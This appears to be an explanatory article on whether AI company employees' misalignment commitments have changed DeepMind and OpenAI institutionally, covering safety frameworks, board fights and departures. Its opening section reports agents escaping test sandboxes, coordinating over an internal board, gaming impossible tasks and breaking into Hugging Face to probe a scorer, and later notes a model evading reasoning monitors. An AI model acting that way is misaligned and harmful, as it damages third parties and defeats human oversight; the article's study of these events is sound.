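# Whether AI company employees' commitments on misalignment risk have produced durable institutional change

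## Staff promises about misalignment and how to tell whether they last

Since the 2010s, people at companies building advanced artificial intelligence have promised to guard against misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not give it. Some founded companies around that promise. Others set up safety teams, wrote policies, signed open letters or quit in public. The companies that matter most are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three are called frontier AI companies because they train the most capable general-purpose models. The question is whether the promises have changed how these companies make decisions, and whether the changes last.

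An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the system must knowingly cause harm against its developers' intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, requiring only that the reason for the harm lie in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it. A chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, but by this definition it is not misaligned.

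### The Hugging Face incident

An event in July 2026 fits both definitions. To measure its models' full hacking ability, OpenAI tested them without some of the safeguards that its public models carry, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent (a running copy of a model with tools and a task) must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

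Some news accounts mention two models and others mention hundreds of agents. Both are right, because many copies of a model can run at once. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did most of the damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of frontier models, counted the agents in an investigation with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In the same report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at around 5%.

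Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the hidden strings without doing the exercises. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

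The agents' written reasoning makes this a clear case of misalignment that is hard to attribute to a misunderstood instruction. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Some agents refused, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them.

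Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and said it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July because of its own alarms, made the connection the next day, and disclosed its part on 21 July. The two fuller reports followed on 26 August and described earlier events. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the internal service in this way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI made repairs after an outage on 4 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Before the incident, the company monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimated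 that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if the system had been running in July.

So people inside the company had seen the signs, but the tests went on. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had complained to executives months earlier about poor monitoring during testing. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. The tests below are meant to check whether rules like these last.

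### Who makes the promises, and what leverage they have

A commitment is a stated promise to do or not do something specific. An employee can pledge to resign if the company crosses some line, a team can take on a mandate, and founders can write a charter. Companies also publish commitments, now most often as safety frameworks, which are written policies that set out what dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. An employee's promise binds only that employee, so staff who want to bind the company have to get its leaders to commit it.

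AI company employees have bargaining power mainly because they are hard to replace. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the theory of labour bargaining to AI researchers and found most of the conditions in their favour. Demand for their skills exceeded supply, and firms could not keep operating with only a few staff. Large technology companies that sell to the public also feared bad publicity. But few of the workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, which would weaken the researchers' position unless demand grew as fast. He also thought staff might become easier to replace if work shifted from research to routine implementation.

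*Researchers United?*, a later Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes the case more strongly. It cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. It also concedes that executives control the budgets, that no single employee may be able to stop a release, and that when people resign over safety, others take their places, often with similar ideas. The last of these limits seems the most serious for anyone who hopes to change a company by resigning.

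Economists call leaving "exit" and arguing "voice". Voice often starts in private. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a proposal that companies agree not to adopt model designs that hide a system's reasoning from humans, and took it to a board member and a senior executive. Voice can also be public, as when more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). Exit can draw even more attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026).

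Resigning partly conflicts with speaking up inside a company, since a person who resigns no longer attends its meetings. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff took that conflict as its starting point. The former OpenAI employee who announced the group urged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times.

The last method is to write the rules before there is much to lose. Founders can decide who sits on the board, who elects its members and what purpose the company must serve while they still hold nearly all the power. Several groups of former OpenAI employees have founded their own companies, including Anthropic, and some said they had left to build AI around different safety values. A founding document is harder to change than a policy page, though how much harder depends on who has the right to amend it.

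### Five tests of durability

Durable institutional change means a rule, body or budget that remains after its supporters leave and still constrains decisions even when this hurts the company's interests.

1. The arrangement survives the departure of its sponsors. OpenAI put Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, on the team that worked with METR and later fired him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*; the test is whether outsiders' access continues without him.
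2. It holds when it is costly. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, which by its own account delayed its research at significant cost.
3. Management alone cannot undo it. Google vowed in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the vow, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported.
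4. It has resources and powers. OpenAI now expects staff who answer its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is a good deal more than a right to be consulted.
5. Outsiders can check it. After scoring 16 companies on promises made to the White House in 2023, with results from 83.3% down to 13.3%, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concluded that future promises need some means of public verification.

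The second test is hard to apply. Until a company has a dangerous model and a rival about to launch, a rule that would stop the release looks the same as one that wouldn't. A rule that has not faced such a situation counts as untested.

The third test is harder to pass than it looks, because a company that breaks its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model without following the steps in its policy. The people who made a promise can usually rewrite it unless a statute, a contract or a separate body with its own powers backs it.

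A company can dissolve a body, such as a safety team, and keep its function by moving the staff and the work elsewhere. It can also keep a body or a document but drop its function, as Google did when it kept its AI principles but removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". A function can also grow without a new body. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Judging what a team's closure has changed therefore requires knowing who now has the duty, how many people and how much computing power they have, and whether they can still say no to anyone. Neither a press headline about a "disbanded" team nor a company's assurance that the work continues is enough to establish this.

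### The evidence and its biases

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves. Every other kind of evidence is partly a way to avoid relying on their accounts, but each has its own bias.

Successive versions of a policy are the strongest evidence, because anyone can compare them. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the earlier page to show that Google had deleted the language. But comparing versions shows only what a company has written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the documents, gives Elon Musk's company xAI 50% on one measure for a commitment to "possibly" survey its employees about future developments. A company that does a lot but documents little of it would score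 badly on such a scale.

Leaks and testimony from former employees can show what a company does in practice, beyond what its policies say. These sources are usually well informed and often suffer for speaking. Among the 30 cases from various industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), more than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and whistleblowing harmed careers in roughly half the cases. Taking that risk is some evidence of sincerity, but it also makes those who speak an unusual group, since contented or frightened colleagues are less likely to come forward. Confidentiality agreements can also limit the facts they give the public to support their warnings. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for alleging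 recklessness with little detail. Accounts of a dismissal are even harder to assess. OpenAI maintains that it fired Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. The three dispute this, and outsiders cannot see the company's records of the case.

Company statements come from people who can see all the evidence but have a motive to report it selectively. OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident twice, which allows an unusually direct check. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and that its models had been trying to get the test solutions. It called one of them a "pre-release model", then corrected this a week later to a research prototype that it had never planned to release. By late August the account also covered the organisation's part in the incident, including the signs that staff had seen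 in May and the decision in June to let a run continue. Nothing suggests that the July statement was dishonest, and OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, but the statement left this part out. The later admissions deserve more trust than the average company statement because they embarrass the company.

Court and securities filings carry legal penalties for falsehood, so they are written more carefully than blog posts. There are also more of them now, because by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. But lawyers write these filings to protect a client or argue a case. A prospectus lists even remote risks to shield the seller, and a complaint in a lawsuit gives one party's version. The threat of litigation also affects what companies are willing to put in writing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025)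 warns that a review showing a company knew of a harm and did not respond could later help prove negligence.

Outside assessments should be the remedy, and METR's investigation was a serious one. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no fee, although they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned repairs, where lasting institutional change would show up. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting. Assessors who depend on being invited back have a reason to be tactful, and staff who fear for their jobs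 may withhold information from any assessor. OpenAI later ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company.

### The problem of cause

Even if a change passes all five tests, staff may have had no part in it. Companies also respond to accidents, regulators, customers and rivals, and these pressures tend to occur at the same time.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, is the standard example of staff power. Some 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles. According to a summary of research in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), workers first leaked information, the press reported it, and the letter followed the coverage. We cannot know whether the letter would have worked without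 that coverage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) also traces the principles to the outcry over Maven. That outcry had died down long before Google changed them.

The events of summer 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The staff letter on pacing appeared about a week later. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in an interview that the industry might have to slow down, and gave the escaped models as a reason. It is also unclear whether the letter counts as staff pressure on management, because some managers signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders.

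The effects of warnings and accidents are easier to separate in the case of OpenAI's security, because the two came years apart. NDTV reported that employees had complained of weak controls since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that some concluded that executives cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The engineers moved to security work only in August 2026, a month after the accident. The warnings were plainly not enough, and the accident was probably the trigger. But the warnings may still have influenced the response. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in tests like the ones that went wrong, and the two employees had asked about monitoring during tests. An accident creates pressure to act, and people who have already worked out what to do are then well placed to influence the response.

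Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that staff caused a change. The case is stronger when the change matches a specific staff demand that the company had resisted, when people involved in the decision credit that demand, or when a rival that faced the same accident and regulators but less pressure from its staff did nothing. Such comparisons between companies are rare because there are only a few frontier companies, and their staff know one another, sign the same letters and move between employers.

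## Google DeepMind's attempts to secure independent oversight

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, first sought outside oversight while selling the company, when they had the most bargaining power. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the companies' later struggle over control. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had invested in DeepMind, recalls in an article carried by the Oxford Martin School that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He thinks DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee its work, though he says he was not privy to the negotiations.

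If Tallinn is right, the founders gave up money for the promise, which is good evidence that they meant it. It is much less clear what they got in return. Google never published the board's membership, and according to the Oxford Martin School article, written after June 2016, the board had made no public progress. By then DeepMind had publicly set up a separate panel to oversee its health projects with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. That panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. DeepMind was therefore able to arrange public outside scrutiny for work that affected patients, but it did not do so for its research on general AI, where Google had far more at stake commercially.

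### The end of the autonomy talks

The founders then sought a separate legal structure, which would have given DeepMind more autonomy than a board could. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended negotiations over it after several years. One of the founders' ideas was nonprofit status for DeepMind, according to a summary of the Journal's report in The Verge Today. Hassabis told staff on a video call that April that the negotiations were over, according to the Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

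The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they were right, the neutral board of 2014 had become a committee made up mostly of the owner's managers.

The founders' bargaining position probably explains much of this. In 2014 they could have sold to another buyer, but by 2021 Google owned DeepMind and was covering its large losses. The founders were asking Google to give up control of a company it was paying for, and they could threaten little besides resigning.

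### What exists instead

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, whose safety oversight now consists of internal committees and a written policy. One committee, the AGI Safety Council led by Legg, advises on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A separate Launch Review forum approves new models, according to an update on Google's responsibility work (Google, 2026).

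The written policy is the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind published the first version on 17 May 2024 and was the third frontier company to adopt such a document, according to the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. Google DeepMind works out how a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the least ability that the harm would require.
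2. It tests models for signs that they are getting close. An "alert threshold" sits a little below the critical one, to leave time to prepare.
3. When a model sets off an alert, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response plan.
4. If the model reaches the critical level, staff write a safety case, which is an argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A governance body must accept the case before the model goes to outside users.

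### How each version treats misalignment

According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the 2024 text offered "a spectrum of mitigation options", which is closer to a list of choices than a set of obligations. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, addressed misalignment separately. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarizes it as covering both misuse and deceptive alignment, the danger that a model will appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Version 2.0 also named the bodies that might approve a response plan, including the AGI Safety Council.

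Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released on 22 September 2025, described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, nobody can rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. At the second, nobody can rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind suggested automated monitoring of written reasoning for the first level, but had no safeguard to suggest for the second and said that research was under way. It called the whole section "illustrative only" and attached no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, so the framework did not oblige Google to do anything if a model reached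 either level.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, merges misalignment with the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, and sets conditions for accepting both. Monitoring, which "may be applied" under version 3.0, is now among the safeguards that "will be applied" if Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. Google DeepMind also removed the words "for example" from the conditions under which it accepts a risk, so they now read as requirements rather than illustrations.

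Two other changes weakened the policy. The first misalignment level keeps almost the same wording but has moved to a new, lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. A model that reaches this stealth threshold needs a risk assessment but no safety case. Google DeepMind also removed the second level, for models that monitoring cannot contain, and did not mention the removal in the list of changes at the end of the document. The policy now covers severe harm from misalignment only through its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one when it can do the whole job of any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

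The table sets out how firmly Google DeepMind commits itself in version 3.1.

| Action | What Google DeepMind undertakes | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new frontier model | Does so before the first external release | A governance body can exempt small, low-risk releases |
| Assess misalignment risk | "Will" do so periodically once a model reaches the stealth threshold | Google makes the assessment |
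| Add safeguards to internal use | "Will" do so | Only if Google judges the risk unacceptable without them |
| Involve outsiders, including governments | "May" do so | Where Google thinks it appropriate |
| Tell governments of a serious unmitigated danger | "Aims" to do so | Only for critical levels, and where sharing would help safety |
| Revisit the Framework | "Will" review it at least once a year | Version 3.0 promised a yearly update |

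Google requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before releasing a model or putting it to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not before developing it further. Development does require adequate security, but Google can judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google DeepMind defends this flexibility by arguing that the science is young and that some costly protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. The second point is reasonable for model theft, since a thief can target the least secure company. But the flexibility also means that lax security at other companies can lower Google's own standard.

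It is hard to tell from the document who makes these decisions. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both leave approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and neither mentions the councils named in version 2.0. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, which says that responsibilities are clearly defined but does not define them. The approving body may be the Launch Review forum. As the newsletter frontierrisk concluded, version 3.1 improves the Framework overall, but its governance section is thin and the Framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The newsletter also noted that this was the only update without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it by adding a passage to its post about version 3.0.

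### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Outsiders with no part in a company's decision can still judge it afterwards if the company publishes its evidence. Google was late to do this in spring 2025. In late March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". On 9 April Fortune reported that the card was still missing and described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government, under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit of May 2024.

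The six-page card was online by 17 April, the date of an archived copy listed by the campaign group PauseAI. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticized the delay and called the information on safety evaluations "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model family was fully available.

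The dispute was over when Google had to publish its test results, which depended on when a release begins. Nobody showed that Google had skipped the tests. Google tied its full report to the final version, although the public could already use the model. Under Google's interpretation, a company can delay its report for as long as it calls a model a preview, and the report appears long after the decision it describes. The Framework still does not settle the question. Its disclosure section deals mainly with telling governments about dangers, and it does not require test results to be published.

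### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's practice has nonetheless improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November 2025, is a separate account of how the company applied its policy to one model, although it still classes misalignment as "exploratory". In October 2026 Google released a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to members of Fairwind, a restricted-access programme. About two weeks later it opened the model to subscribers and developers and explained the safeguards at the same time, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on testing by independent outsiders.

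Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the main finding on misalignment from Google's report: Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth threshold. Google had built a system that monitors its AI agents' actions and written reasoning and alerts a dedicated response team. It had also assessed the risk of losing control of its models, which it had not done in earlier reports. Google says it avoids training models against these monitors because that might teach them to hide their reasoning.

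Mowshowitz reads the results as showing that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard problems. This ability brings Argon closer to the second misalignment level, which Google DeepMind deleted in April. The drop in performance is somewhat reassuring, since the most dangerous plans would presumably be hard problems, but later models may not have the same limitation.

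Mowshowitz also objects to Google's method of reaching the report's conclusions by running many tests and then forming an overall judgement, as its main competitors increasingly do. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one without it. The three leading companies' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he thinks "no one is willing to commit to anything". In Argon's case, the process produced monitoring and a detailed public assessment but did not prevent the release. Google itself judged the remaining risk acceptable, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result would have had to be to stop the release.

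### Departures in 2026

Three safety researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026 publicly gave their reasons, but only Alex Turner's were mainly about Google. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in July that he left over a Pentagon contract that, in his view, did not guard against autonomous weapons or AI mass surveillance. Turner said he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (Mowshowitz) points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that something like this would not happen. Military use is a separate issue from misalignment, but the episode bears on how well the 2014 condition held, because twelve years later the people who cared about it could only argue with management and then leave.

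Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation on 14 September. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and called current understanding of how to train systems that want what humans want "extremely rudimentary", according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. He said that capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research and cited the Hugging Face incident. The remarks that Asianet Newsable reports concern the field as a whole, though some have taken them as a charge that Google was giving alignment work a lower priority. A laboratory could expand its alignment team every year and still fit his description. The remarks are evidence of a well-placed insider's worry, but they reveal little about Google's budgets or decisions.

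Josh Engels, formerly of the AGI safety team, had posted two days earlier. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but had left three weeks before to join METR, and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports his view that AI companies need more organisations to hold them accountable from different angles. He evidently thought he could do more about the risk from outside the company.

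Neither news report includes a response from Google to the two men. The day before Chughtai's post, Hassabis endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace development.

Hassabis now wants oversight from outside Google. In July 2026 he proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis suggested that this could later become mandatory, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The tests would cover attempts by AI agents to get around safety guardrails, as well as cybersecurity and biological threats. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from AI, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once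 the body found a model dangerous. The 2014 board would have faced the same problem, since a neutral panel that can inspect a company's work but not block it leaves the decision with the company. A public body would still have one advantage over anything the founders negotiated with Google, because Google could not replace the body's members with Google executives.

As of December 2026, Google DeepMind has no independent board or separate legal structure. Its safety policy is more detailed than it was in 2024, but Google's own committees apply it and Google can rewrite it.

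## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI's founders built oversight into the organisation before it had a product or outside investors, whereas DeepMind's founders asked Google for oversight while selling their company. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

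In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles on sharing the benefits of AGI, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Its most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's leaders feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met the conditions.

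OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics including a former OpenAI employee, describes the main protections. OpenAI capped investors' profits and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit. It also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the licence to Microsoft, its largest investor. On paper, the directors had no duty to enrich investors and could refuse to sell AGI, even though it might be the company's most valuable product.

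### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power by dismissing Altman as chief executive. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave almost no details. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; and two technology entrepreneurs, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

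More of their reasons came out under oath in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, reached trial. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). In recorded depositions, Toner said that safety had become a lower priority as OpenAI took on a profit-making arm, and McCauley said that small interactions had given her "real doubt" about trusting Altman, Courthouse News reported. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. An expert witness for Musk testified that no board could accept such conduct, if it had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra.

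The directors' complaint seems to have been mainly about the chief executive's honesty, which also matters for safety because part-time directors depend on him for most of what they know about the company. If they cannot trust his reports, they cannot tell whether a model has passed its safety review.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them somewhere to go. California Insider reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had proposed a new AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any staff who left. He wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would also have cost Microsoft its investment.

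Altman returned as chief executive within a week. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the employees' opposition kept it from making the dismissal last, because OpenAI could do little for its mission or anyone else without them. The staff used the bargaining power that Belfield described against the board, which was supposed to restrain the company. This may be the most effective collective action that an AI company's staff have taken.

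The signatories' motives are harder to establish. Money is one plausible explanation. Many employees held shares, and Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, that would have let them turn those shares into cash. But some gave a different reason. Sutskever testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the court that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI falling apart. Sutskever's signature shows that a person could sign without trusting Altman, but it does not rule out a financial motive, since he had shares too.

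The board's silence probably contributed. Employees had heard almost no argument for the dismissal, but they could easily see the threat to their jobs. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of them, especially those who worked on safety.

The threat to join Microsoft is better evidence of the signatories' motives than what people said afterwards. Microsoft is a for-profit company with no nonprofit board above it, so people who mainly wanted to preserve the nonprofit's restraint on AI development are unlikely to have threatened to move the work there. Most signatories presumably either did not consider the board an important safeguard or thought these directors had failed at the job. The letter does not show how many acted for money and how many out of loyalty to colleagues or the project.

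### A safety committee with Altman on it

On 28 May 2024, the new board created a Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable AI, had left shortly before. Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

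Altman sat on the safety committee while it reviewed safeguards he was responsible for, and he could then vote on its advice as a director. This ended in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and the board made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September, which it did not publish. The committee now oversaw safety practices in the development and release of models, and it could delay a launch. But its powers came from a board resolution, so the board could have removed them with a later one.

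### The fight over the nonprofit's control

By then OpenAI's leaders were planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Altman's dismissal and return had prompted the restructuring effort, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI argued that investors would not otherwise provide the money it needed. It had to finish the conversion by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to a Reuters report carried in TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*.

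In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to have its business run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain concluded that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more say over OpenAI's technology than any other minority shareholder.

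In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief opposing the plan in Musk's case. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that people inside the company had treated its founding commitments as binding. The same month, more than fifty organisations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, they wanted him to value the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable work.

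OpenAI had already conceded the central point on 5 May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The department has an interest in taking credit, but its explanation is plausible because the two attorneys general could have sued to block the deal. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees' brief, so the brief cannot have prompted her review.

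Former employees may still have influenced the terms. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was one of the people behind Not For Private Gain's campaign, and the group found that the final deal addressed many of the concerns it had raised that May. This makes it more likely that former employees had some influence, but charity lawyers might well have asked for the same things without them.

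OpenAI completed its restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It lost its right to govern AGI. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits and ended the nonprofit's control over daily business, except for safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the right to extra shares gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, which could affect its safety committee's judgement about releasing a model.

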